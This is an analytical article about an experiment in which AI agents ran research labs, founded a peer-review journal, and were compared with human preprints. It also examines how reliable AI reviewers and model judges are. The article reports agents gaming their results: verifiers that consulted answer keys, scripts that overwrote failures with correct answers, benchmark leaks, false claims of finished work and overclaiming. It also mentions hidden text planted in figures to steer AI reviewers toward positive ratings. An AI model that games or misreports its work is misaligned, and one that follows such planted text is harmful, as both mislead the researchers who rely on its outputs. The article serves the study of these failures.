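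Other research also suggests that AI-written papers overclaim. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that the team behind an earlier agent system had to "temper overoptimistic claims" while the paper was being written. The operators in Agent alphaXiv were not supposed to edit papers, so they should have left such claims alone. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers in a test, and 84 percent of the papers had integrity defects. Integrity defects probably include more than overclaiming, so the similarity between the two rates may be a coincidence.

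Human authors overclaim too, though at lower measured rates. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* compared the conclusions of 60 abstracts with the main results in the full papers and found that 20 overstated them. Eleven of the 44 abstracts that claimed a treatment was superior came from papers whose main results were mixed or not significant. The gap between one-third for these abstracts and three-quarters for the agents probably exaggerates how much worse the agents were, because a referee who can object to any sentence, as in the agents' journal, will find more overclaiming than someone who checks a single conclusion against a fixed list of outcomes.

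Comparing the abstract with the results section is still the quickest way to find an overclaim. *"Spin" in wound care research* looked at 37 abstracts that claimed a treatment worked. Fifteen gave either no statistical analysis or only non-significant findings to support the claim. Another fifteen mentioned only significant results, although many of those trials had non-significant ones in the main text. Readers of an agent's paper should also check whether the conclusion is broader than the experiment. If the agent tested one half-billion-parameter model on one set of arithmetic questions, it should not present the result in its abstract as a finding about how language models learn.

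## The journal the agents founded

In the final week of the experiment, agents in one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research. Agents had been able to criticise one another's studies on the server since August, but the journal made reviewing a regular job. According to Maier, submissions waited in a queue for a panel of referee agents, and an agent editor ran the process. The referees read the manuscript but not the code or data.

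The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in API costs, the fees developers charge for using their models over the internet. That comes to 3.7 cents per review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), for which six AI reviewers repeatedly rated 150 research papers, reports an average of 5.8 cents across 23,652 reviews. In that study, a review by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, cost about 3 cents, while one by the larger Claude Sonnet cost 29 cents. At Sonnet's price the journal would have spent about $410, so its referees probably ran on cheap models or read short manuscripts.

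The choice of model affects the ratings as well as the cost. In the same test, Haiku and Sonnet rated only 7 to 17 percent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other four reviewers did so for 80 to 99 percent. For comparison, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted 27.4 percent of its submissions in 2026. A journal that relied on such ratings alone could publish nearly everything or very little, depending on the model.

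Most of the 936 studies may not have gone through the journal. Maier gives the number of reviews, 1,408, but not the number of submissions. If every manuscript had three referees and two rounds of review, those reviews would cover about 235 manuscripts, a quarter of the total. The journal also opened after eleven of the twelve weeks, too late to influence how the agents designed most of their experiments.

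### The credit outage

The referee panel stopped at some point that week when its credits ran out, leaving three submissions in the queue. The agent editor was still running, presumably on a different account, and it read the submissions' code instead of waiting for the panel. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between the code and the claim in all three.

Maier describes each flaw in a few words, so the numbers in the following examples are invented.

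One submission used a verifier, a program that checks a model's proposed answers and picks one to keep. Verifiers are useful because a model that fails on one try may succeed on another, and a good verifier can identify the correct one. This one looked up the answer key. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of questions right on a single try and has eight independent tries at each question. At least one try will be right on 1 − 0.6^8, or 98 percent, of the questions, and a verifier with the key will always pick it. The paper would report 98 percent accuracy, but nobody could achieve that in practice, because a question that still needs an answer has no key. A test script needs the key to score the final answers, but the verifier must pick those answers without it.

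In another submission, the agent included in the prompt the functions that the model was supposed to discover. For example, an agent might generate a table of numbers by adding a square and a sine wave, then ask a model to work out the formula from 20 candidate functions, which make 190 possible pairs. If the prompt names the square and the sine, only one pair is left, and the model only has to work out how much of each to use. Its formula will be correct, but that is no evidence that it can discover formulas.

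The remaining submission had a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Programmers sometimes have a good reason to do this. In a task with several steps, one wrong result spoils every step after it, so a script may insert the correct result to test the later steps separately. But if the script counts the inserted answers as the model's own, two methods that solve 55 and 80 of 100 problems would both score 100, and an agent might conclude that the weaker one works just as well.

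The ledger would not have revealed any of this, and the panel could have caught the flaws only from evidence in the manuscripts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer who sees only the text could not tell if an author had made up all of a paper's ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors did about as well as chance when they saw only the paper, and much better when they had code and logs.

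The outage was lucky for the journal, at least for these three submissions, because if the credits had lasted, the manuscripts would have gone to referees that never opened the code. The journal could also have given its referees the code and a way to run it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers gave three AI reviewers the files behind papers from *Nature*-family journals, including the submitted code, along with a terminal for running commands. With that setup, the alphaXiv journal's reviews would probably not have cost under four cents each.

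### How common such flaws are

Three submissions are a small sample, but if only a third of the journal's submissions had a gap of this kind, the chance of all three having one would be about 1 in 27. The share was therefore probably higher than a third, unless the three had something in common, such as coming from the same laboratory.

A larger test suggests that a high share is plausible. *Into the Unknown* (2026), apparently the original paper on the 135-paper test that EconoTimes reported, reports that in 90 of the 135 submissions, or two-thirds, the paper did not match its code. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 contained false claims that the agent had finished some piece of work. At a rate of two-thirds, three mismatches in a row would happen about 30 percent of the time, so the editor's result would not be unusual.

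Some of those 90 mismatches may have been much less serious than the case of the verifier that had the answer key. The closest match to the overwriting script is a hard-coded result, where an agent types a number into the program instead of computing it. Only two of the 135 submissions had one, and both came from open-weight models. Even if gaps between paper and code are common, the three cases the alphaXiv editor came across may have been unusually bad.

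### The withdrawn submission

The editor issued a warning about what it had found. About a hundred seconds later, another agent audited its own submission and withdrew it after finding a benchmark leak, meaning that answers to the test questions had reached the system being tested. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Both percentages fit a test of 48 questions, with 44 correct answers before the agent removed the leak and 31 after. If that is right, and guessing would get half of the questions right, then guessing would produce a score at least as far from half as 31 about 6 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit. The 95 percent interval for the true accuracy would run from about 50 to 78 percent. So the agent was right to withdraw its claim, but the lower score doesn't show that the method was useless.

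A human author might need days to go back through a project after hearing about someone else's mistake. The agent was impressively fast, so it could have done the same audit before submitting, with little effort. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask others to check it, and this submission supports that idea. The agent could evidently find the leak, but only looked for it after the editor had found faults in other submissions. Maier mentions no other agent that responded to the warning this way, although others may have audited their papers and found nothing wrong.

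### Making authors review

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam presented a different design in November 2026, an experimental preprint server called MoltJournal. Torres explains that it has no editor-in-chief and that agents earn publishing credits only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

The credit rule guards against a shortage of reviewers. Hahnel asks who will check the papers if everyone can publish, and MoltJournal gives that job to the authors. If each paper needs three reviews, there will be enough as long as every author writes three for each paper it submits. An editor must approve the reviews, which is meant to stop agents from collecting credits for a few lines of empty praise but also gives the editors more work.

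Such a rule would also slow down prolific human authors, because a careful review can take a day or more, but it would hardly slow down agents. At the Journal of Agent Research's prices, three reviews cost 11 cents, so a laboratory that wanted to submit a hundred papers could earn the credits for about $11. The rule ensures that reviewing increases with submissions, but it won't limit the number of papers.

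Software enforces MoltJournal's rules, and anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision. This guards against favouritism and unnoticed changes to the record, such as an editor quietly dropping a harsh review. But the alphaXiv journal's best catch came from an editor that departed from the usual procedure. A server that runs strictly by rules therefore needs a rule requiring somebody to read the code.

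### Mixing model families

MoltJournal also draws each review panel from different model families where it can. Maier reports that many of the alphaXiv agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model families. If two-thirds of a community's agents ran on Claude, about three-quarters of randomly chosen three-referee panels would have at least two Claude referees.

A separate reviewer from the same family can still help, but not reliably. Torres summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team in a protein design competition had some agents only review the others' work. This improved the results but did not guarantee that they were correct, because the agents shared assumptions.

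Deliberate gaming is another risk. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that an AI author from the same model family as its reviewer may be able to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. It also cites audits in which language models inflated the scores of papers written by language models and rewarded confident overclaiming. The alphaXiv journal's referees, however, were not lenient about overclaiming. Human authors have begun to game AI reviewers too. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. A trick that works on one model family may fail on another, which is a further reason to mix families.

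However, mixing models helps less than one would expect from the number of referees. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Together, the eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. They also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified.

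When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Members of a mixed panel should therefore write their reviews separately, or the panel will lose some of the variety it was meant to provide. Wei's team also tested nine models as editors deciding whether to accept papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they worked from human reviews. The journal on alphaXiv has both AI referees and an AI editor, the arrangement that led to more disagreement with the conference.

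The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, and doesn't credit the models for finding problems that people missed. The panels may therefore be somewhat better than these figures suggest. But even a perfect mix of model families wouldn't have helped with the three queued submissions if every referee had read only the text.

### Making a person answer for the paper

GenRxiv doesn't allow agents to be authors, and a named researcher has to promise to have checked each paper. Authors don't have to say what AI contributed, because the archive holds them equally responsible either way. An agent can prepare the submission by following a guide that the site provides for agents.

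A GenRxiv paper has a named person whom readers can ask for a correction, which guards against papers that nobody takes responsibility for. The alphaXiv agent could withdraw its leaky study because it was still running when the editor warned it. But the experiment ended within days, and if a reader now finds a similar leak in another study, the agent that wrote it may no longer be running.

But the promise is only as reliable as the signer's checks. Someone who read the three queued manuscripts carefully but never opened the scripts could have signed for all of them in good faith.

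## Reviewing the text and running the code

The referees at the Journal of Agent Research read manuscripts without opening the code. A small paired test, using 16 drafts with a known flaw and a corrected version of each, gives some indication of how reliable their objections were. Maier reports that the referees caught the flaw in 11 of the original drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions.

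The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees objected to it. Suppose a draft reports that a model solved 80 of 100 problems, when a script had filled in 25 of the answers. The corrected draft describes the same experiment but includes the fact that the script filled them in. A referee that suspected this in the first draft finds it confirmed in the second and objects again. The journal's editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

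An objection is useful to an editor only if referees object more often to broken drafts than to sound ones. If half of all drafts are broken, 11 of every 21 objections will concern a broken draft, so an objection raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50 to about 52 percent. If no referee objects, the chance falls to 45 percent, so an editor who relied on objections would do only slightly better than chance.

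Sixteen pairs is a small sample, however. Referees that objected, on average, to 80 percent of broken drafts and 50 percent of corrected ones would still produce counts this close, or closer, about one time in ten. Even with such referees, an objection would raise the chance that a draft is broken only to 62 percent.

Reviewers can fairly object to a weakness that the author has admitted, but this leaves an agent with almost nothing to gain by admitting it. *Prestige over merit* (2025) mentions earlier evidence that AI reviewers are biased against honest disclosure of limitations. Zhang and colleagues noticed, however, that AI reviewers gave papers with negative results credit for honesty that human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. Admitting that a hypothesis failed may therefore help an agent in review, while admitting that a method was faulty may hurt it.

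### Errors that show in the text

Text-only reviewers do better when the error is visible in the text. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. Twelve reviewing systems then read both the altered and clean copies. Given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. With much longer instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1 percent of the errors in the machine learning papers.

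For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to clean copies were clearly false, compared with the journal's 10 out of 16. The comparison is uneven because the clean copies had no trace of the planted errors, while the corrected drafts still had the weakness and described it. The planted errors, such as percentages that added up to more than 100, were also easier to find from the text.

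Flaws that require knowledge of a field are harder to catch. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026) summarises a test in which four models reviewed 200 papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, each with one planted flaw of this kind. The models caught between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. The share of papers for which they recommended major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5 percent for one model to 100 percent for another, which would not help an editor distinguish between papers.

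*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) also gives strong evidence in favour of AI reviewers. It compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure the two researchers could construct. This doesn't conflict with the journal's result, because a human expert who gets only the manuscript can't see a hidden answer key either. Much of the weakness comes from what the referee gets to read, so replacing the AI with a person would not remove it.

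### Turning criticisms into scripts

In a larger test, a guest editor at the journal turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. For example, if a referee suspected that a gain came from one lucky training run, a script could leave out that run and recalculate the result. According to Maier, major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49 percent), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20 percent).

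The referees' severity labels were informative but unreliable. Major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely as minor ones to overturn a paper's conclusion, but 24 of the 101 criticisms that did so were labeled minor. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed those 24, and half of the scripts the editor ran would still have left the conclusion unchanged.

Many of the studies' conclusions evidently depended on a choice that a referee could question. Agents had reproduced every headline claim they audited, but those audits repeated the original calculation on saved files, while the guest editor's scripts changed it. The share of studies affected is unknown, because several criticisms may concern the same study and the journal probably received only a fraction of the 936. Maier also doesn't define "overturned", which could mean anything from a reversed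 effect to a *p*-value that moved from 0.04 to 0.06.

Whoever writes a script also has some choice in how to write it, and may choose a version that breaks the result. The result broke for 20 percent of minor criticisms, which is roughly how often almost any change would have broken it. The rate for major criticisms was much higher.

In one test, the referees' objections barely separated broken drafts from corrected ones, but in the other, half of their serious criticisms held up. The likely explanation is that the referees know what tends to go wrong in studies of this kind but can't tell from the text whether it went wrong in the one they are reading. Their criticisms are therefore useful as a list of things to check. At under four cents a review, a journal can afford to collect many criticisms and run scripts to find out which ones matter.

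### Scores for scrambled papers

A model judge is a language model that scores papers on a fixed scale. Maier reports that all 21 text-only judge configurations using hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, failed a simple check with word-scrambled text. A configuration is a particular combination of model, instructions and settings, so the 21 may involve far fewer than 21 models.

In such a check, someone shuffles the words of a paper and asks the judge to score both versions. "Easy examples first raised accuracy by four points" might become "four accuracy first by points examples raised easy". The shuffled paper has the same length and vocabulary as the original but no argument, so a sound judge should score it far lower. Maier doesn't say how much lower the score had to be for a judge to pass. A very strict pass mark could make every judge fail, but Maier calls the check simple,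 which suggests that the mark was lenient.

If a judge can't separate the two versions, its score must come largely from features that shuffling doesn't change, such as length or the number of technical terms. An agent could then raise a paper's score by adding the right words without improving the research. The risk is greatest when an agent repeatedly revises a paper to raise its score, because the agent will keep whatever changes work. The failure also casts some doubt on the comparison of the agents' papers with human preprints, which used two text-only Gemini judges.

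The problem dates back to at least 2024, when *Are We There Yet?* reported that one AI review system wrote a fluent review of an empty paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that newer models still described figures they had not been given. When they had the figures, their scores rose slightly and they caught fewer errors.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, found that a review score can depend very little on a paper's evidence. They altered five numbers in each of 60 papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the text, then had three Claude models review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, this drop was smaller than the usual difference between two scores for the same unchanged paper. They also tried removing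 the experiments section and every table. In response, Opus, the largest model, lowered its scores by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku, the smallest, not at all.

An editor should therefore read what an AI referee writes and largely ignore its score.

### What changed when reviewers saw the files

The 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected came from ResearchArena, a test published in May 2026 that compared both kinds of review. Three coding agents each produced three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. Given only short guidelines, they chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system calibrated to ICLR's ten-point scale, scored each paper from the manuscript alone. All three coding agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers examined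 each paper, its files and its reviews by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with the files | 4.59 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with wrong numbers or settings | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers with fabricated or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. But the Stanford reviewer was also poor at recognising good human papers. It scored 100 accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than 100 rejected ones, whereas human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. It recommended accepting 76 percent of the accepted papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32 percent of all submissions, and at that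 rate it would accept 41 percent of those the reviewer recommended.

All three agents' scores dropped once reviewers had the files. This is weaker evidence for code-based review than it seems, because the reviewers also changed. On Zhang and colleagues' project page, Codex gives the same papers an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gives them 5.7. With Kimi Code as the only reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have scored 6.2, higher than the manuscript-only reviewer rated them. A fair test would have the same model score each paper twice, once with the files and once without.

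The faults found by hand are better evidence. The mismatch rates in the published paper, such as 31 percent for Claude Code, cover only papers in which both the numbers and the settings were wrong. The much higher totals in the table come from the project page, which also counts papers with only one kind of mismatch. The researchers confirmed most of the problems that Codex and Claude Code flagged as reviewers. Kimi Code made the most superficial checks and raised some false alarms.

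Experiments count as underpowered here if they are too narrow for the claim, for instance because they use one small dataset or a single random seed. A referee who reads only the text can often catch this, since honest manuscripts state the number of datasets and seeds. Codex's papers show why an editor needs both kinds of review. They matched their files most often, yet 41 percent of them had underpowered experiments, and rerunning the code would only have confirmed the narrow result.

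### Editors that rely on AI reviews

An editor who never opens the files depends on the reviews. The nine AI editors in Wei's study disagreed with the conference about twice as often when they used AI reviews instead of human ones. Newsroom America describes one paper that the conference had rejected. All nine editors recommended accepting it after reading AI reviews, but when they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it.

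This example may exaggerate the harm. The conference had presumably based its decisions on those same human reviews, so editors that read them could more easily predict the outcome. New human reviews would probably also have led to more disagreement with those decisions. But the example shows how readily the editors followed the reviews they were given, and having nine editors vote did not prevent this because all nine had read the same reviews. The alphaXiv editor examined the code only because it had no reviews to follow.

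### The price of running the code

That editor checked three submissions in at most 15 minutes, or five minutes each. At that pace, a single agent could read the code of all 936 studies in 78 hours. Rerunning the experiments takes far longer. The ResearchArena agents spent between 4 and 13 hours on each paper, mostly on experiments, so a complete rerun can take a reviewer several hours on the same hardware.

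Nguyen and Bagci propose a check that takes less computation. Whenever a writing agent types a number, it also writes a few lines of code that recompute the number from the raw data, and a program reruns that code after each edit. Rerunning the code takes less than a second on most papers and needs no language model. In a sample of numbers written by agents, the method caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found by hand. The alphaXiv ledger gives a checker the output file behind each number, and code like this would also show how the number was calculated from that file.

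The check has to run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts and had Claude Sonnet revise them. About 3.1 errors per paper remained with no check, and 3.0 remained when Sonnet could choose whether to run it. None remained when the check ran automatically after every edit. Zubeldia and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Claude Code as a reviewer. Given a one-sentence instruction and a full set of tools, it wrote no scripts and found 28.8 percent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0 percent. If a journal only gives its referees access to the code, they may never run it.

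Code reviewers also raise false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, written as code. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. If half of all designs are faulty and a model misses 3.5 percent of those, a design it rejects has a 98 percent chance of being faulty when the model rejects 2 percent of correct designs, and a 62 percent chance when it rejects 59 percent. Both are well above the 52 percent for the journal's text-only referees. But a short hardware module is much easier to review than a whole research project, so models would probably do worse on research projects.

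Part of the work can be standardised. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, describes a World Bank team's code-review tool that has more than 60 checks. The tool reads the code without changing it and sorts its findings by severity.

### Faults that running the code cannot reveal

In both errors that Nguyen and Bagci's method missed, the code worked correctly but calculated the wrong thing. In one case, a paper reported 14 data series and the code counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the right number was 12. Running the code can confirm the count of 14, but someone still has to compare the calculation with the paper's wording to see that they refer to different quantities.

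A badly chosen question is even harder to detect. An agent could test whether an extra blank line in the prompt changes a small model's arithmetic, use many seeds, and report the result with a correct confidence interval. Every script would run and every number would match, but the study would still not be worth reading. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments out of their test because these are much harder to quantify and generally have no clear right answer.

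*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses human judgement for this part. An agent works on the central question of a strong unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. They have worked on the same problem, so they can recognise a poor choice of data or a conclusion that doesn't follow, even when the code is correct. But people chose the question, so the grades are weak evidence of whether an agent would have found a good one itself.

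## Comparing the agents' papers with human preprints

The organisers compared the agents' research with human research by having AI models score both. According to Maier, two of Google's Gemini models read 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints that appeared on arXiv in the same months. The models scored each paper on a 10-point scale from its full text, without author information, code or data.

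| Criterion | Agents' average lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Claim calibration is how well the strength of a paper's claims fits its evidence. Reproducibility detail is how much of the information needed to repeat the work appears in the paper.

The agents' overall lead over the human preprints in the table came from a single laboratory, and the judges that scored the papers could not check the experiments. The table therefore gives weaker support than it seems to for the Times Higher Education report that the agents "produced more rigorous scientific research than humans", and for a similar report in Hebrew by בליזובסקי.

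### Matching and blinding

Matching pairs each agent paper with a human paper that resembles it in ways that could otherwise distort the scores. Dates matter because a paper from 2023 would use older models and might propose an idea that has since become common. Topic and type of study matter too, since a theory paper has few experiments to judge for rigour. Maier mentions only the months, so it is unclear whether the organisers also matched the papers in other ways.

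arXiv preprints are also a fairly low standard for comparison, because most new ones have not been peer reviewed. arXiv received so many machine-written submissions in these months that the models running the agents probably also helped write some of the "human" preprints.

Blinding keeps judges from knowing who wrote a paper, so that they can't favour one group. Removing the names hides only the most obvious clue, because an agent's paper is still recognisable if it mentions its ledger or cites other studies on the agents' server. Style can also be a clue. In the 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected, 28 percent of the titles by OpenAI's Codex were questions, while Kimi Code never used a question and titled 85 percent of its papers with a name followed by a colon and a subtitle.

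The organisers could have tested the blinding by asking the judges to guess which paper in each pair an agent had written, but Maier doesn't mention such a test. If the judges guessed right about half the time, the blinding worked.

### How one laboratory produced the lead

Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from Lab 1's structured replication pipeline. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant.

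Some invented numbers show how one strong group can produce a lead for everybody.

| | Pairs of papers | Agents' average | Humans' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratory | 80 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2.0 |
| 34 other laboratories | 120 | 5.4 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| All together | 200 | 6.24 | 5.5 | +0.74 |

The bottom row shows the agents' papers scoring three-quarters of a point higher than the human preprints on average, even though 34 of the 35 laboratories were no better than the humans. That figure is an average over papers. If each laboratory counted once, the average difference would be −0.04, which is the more relevant figure for predicting how a new group of agents would perform.

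Lab 1 must have supplied a large share of the 202 studies in the real comparison. Suppose that the overall advantage is +0.93, the plain average of the five differences, and that it all came from Lab 1. If Lab 1's share of the studies had matched its share of the agents (62 of 936), it would have needed an average lead of 14 points, which is impossible on a 10-point scale. Even with a 3-point lead, it would have had to supply nearly a third of the studies. Lab 1 ran the longest, so it may have written more papers.

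For the other laboratories, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the papers and preprints were equally good. Treating it as proof would repeat the agents' own mistake with null results. Without a confidence interval, readers cannot tell whether the papers were as good as the preprints, somewhat worse or slightly better.

### Why a replication pipeline would score well

Maier doesn't describe the steps of Lab 1's pipeline, but the kind of work it did would explain much of the pattern in the scores. Suppose an earlier paper claims that a training trick raises a small model's accuracy by four points. An agent that replicates it starts with a claim, a known method and a number to compare its result with. It might run the experiment with five random seeds and report that the gain was 1.2 points and appeared in three of the five runs. The resulting paper will almost certainly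 describe the method in detail and keep its conclusion close to the evidence, but it will contain no new idea.

Most machine learning preprints propose something new, so their authors have to build the method, choose the tests and argue that the result matters. If the organisers compared Lab 1's replications with preprints of that kind, part of the two-point lead in rigour is due to the type of paper rather than to whether agents or humans wrote it. It would have been fairer to compare the replications with human replication studies.

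The pipeline may still be the most useful part of the comparison. The agents in the other laboratories used many of the same models and had no lead, so organisation seems to have mattered more than having agents do the work, and a human laboratory could organise itself the same way. But Lab 1 is a single case, with its own operators and more time than the laboratories that joined later, so the evidence that the pipeline made the difference is suggestive at best. To test this, the organisers would have to give the pipeline to a random half of the laboratories and compare them with the rest.

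### The two judges

The two Gemini models scored the papers for this comparison, and none of the published accounts mentions a human expert who did so. Torres writes that "raters" scored the agents' studies higher on rigour, which could make readers think the raters were people.

It is also unclear from the accounts whether these two judges were among the 21 text-only configurations that failed the check with word-scrambled papers. Either way, nobody has reported that they can pass it. A judge that responds mainly to vocabulary could give a high mark for rigour to any paper that often mentions seeds, confidence intervals and limitations. The organisers could test for this by scrambling the papers in both groups and scoring them again. If the agents still led by two points, the lead would come from their choice of words.

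The agents' largest lead was in claim calibration, which is hard to reconcile with their own journal flagging overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Perhaps Lab 1's papers were much better than those submissions, or the human preprints overclaimed even more. The Gemini judges may also have rewarded honesty about negative results, as the AI reviewers did in Zhang and colleagues' test. Most of the agents' studies did not support their main hypothesis, so the agents had many chances to earn that credit.

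Zhang and colleagues also found that a text-only reviewer can rank topics in the opposite order from reviewers who have the files. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which read only manuscripts, scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher on topics that needed a GPU than on topics that didn't. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored all three agents slightly higher on the topics that needed no GPU. The researchers attribute the difference to agents writing more polished papers in well-established fields such as computer vision, where the experiments are also harder to run correctly. Most of the alphaXiv studies were in machine learning, where polished writing could mislead a text-only reviewer in the same way.

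Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR in the Stanford reviewer's scores, but the reviewer recommended accepting only 41 percent of them, compared with about 60 percent of human submissions. The human figure weights accepted and rejected papers by the conference's acceptance rate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

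### Do models favour machine-written papers?

A judge might also prefer papers because a model wrote them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cites research by Panickssery and colleagues on evaluators that recognise and favour their own text. This self-preference should be small here, since the judges were Gemini models and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude. Zubeldia and colleagues had three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether AI reviewers had found planted errors, and found no favouritism within model families large enough to inflate the results. But deciding whether a review mentions a known error requires much less subjective judgement than scoring a whole paper.

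A general preference for machine-written text would be more serious. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. With a Qwen model from Alibaba as the judge, the human drafts scored 310 for overall usefulness and drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess. That gap means a human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000. The judge and the writer came from different companies, so using Gemini to judge Claude's papers does not rule out such a preference.

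*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a milder preference in full research papers. All three models used as reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched human ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. Of the 30 judgements, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and three were ties. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in four. The pairs with the largest leads were also those where the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so the test is better evidence that these leads were unreliable than that people generally prefer the human papers.

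The alphaXiv scores are some evidence against a large bias toward machine-written text. Agents also wrote the papers from Labs 2 to 35, and such a bias should have helped those papers as much as it helped Lab 1's, but the same judges did not score them above the human preprints. The bias could still exist if those papers were worse than the human preprints and it raised their scores to about the same level. Scores from human judges could rule that out. Comparing Lab 1 with the other labs avoids this problem because agents wrote all of the papers. The claim that Lab 1's papers looked more rigorous than other agents' papers is therefore safer than the claim that they were more rigorous than human ones.

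### The case for using models

Model judges can read the 404 papers in this comparison in hours, for very little money. At three hours per paper, a person would need about 30 working weeks to read each one once, and a second opinion would double that. Model prices are also still falling. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest price for catching half of the errors in policy papers fell about 90-fold in a year.

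Models are also easier to blind than human experts, who may have already read one of the arXiv preprints or can find its authors by searching for the title. A model without web access can't search, and papers this new were probably not in its training data.

The same two judges, with the same instructions, can also score every paper. With human reviewers, a strict one might get more of the agents' papers than a lenient one. Models are often too generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. But if a judge adds two points to every paper's score, the difference between the two groups' averages stays the same.

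Some errors don't cancel out this way. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites research showing that model reviewers inflate the ratings of weaker papers and are less sensitive to quality, which would make a true difference look smaller. The human lead in novelty might therefore be larger than 0.39 points.

Comparing more papers reduces only random error. If the Gemini scores varied as much as the Stanford reviewer's did in Zhang and colleagues' test, chance would rarely move an average difference across 202 pairs by more than 0.14 points. Even the gap in novelty is much larger than that. But if both judges reward cautious wording, using 2,000 pairs instead of 200 would not remove that bias. A second judge from the same model family does little to guard against it. A judge from another company would have been better, and a sample of human scores better still.

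### Human scores at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a conference held online a year earlier, on 22 October 2025, had such a sample. AI systems were the main authors and first reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. Agents4Science published the AI and human scores, so anyone can compare them.

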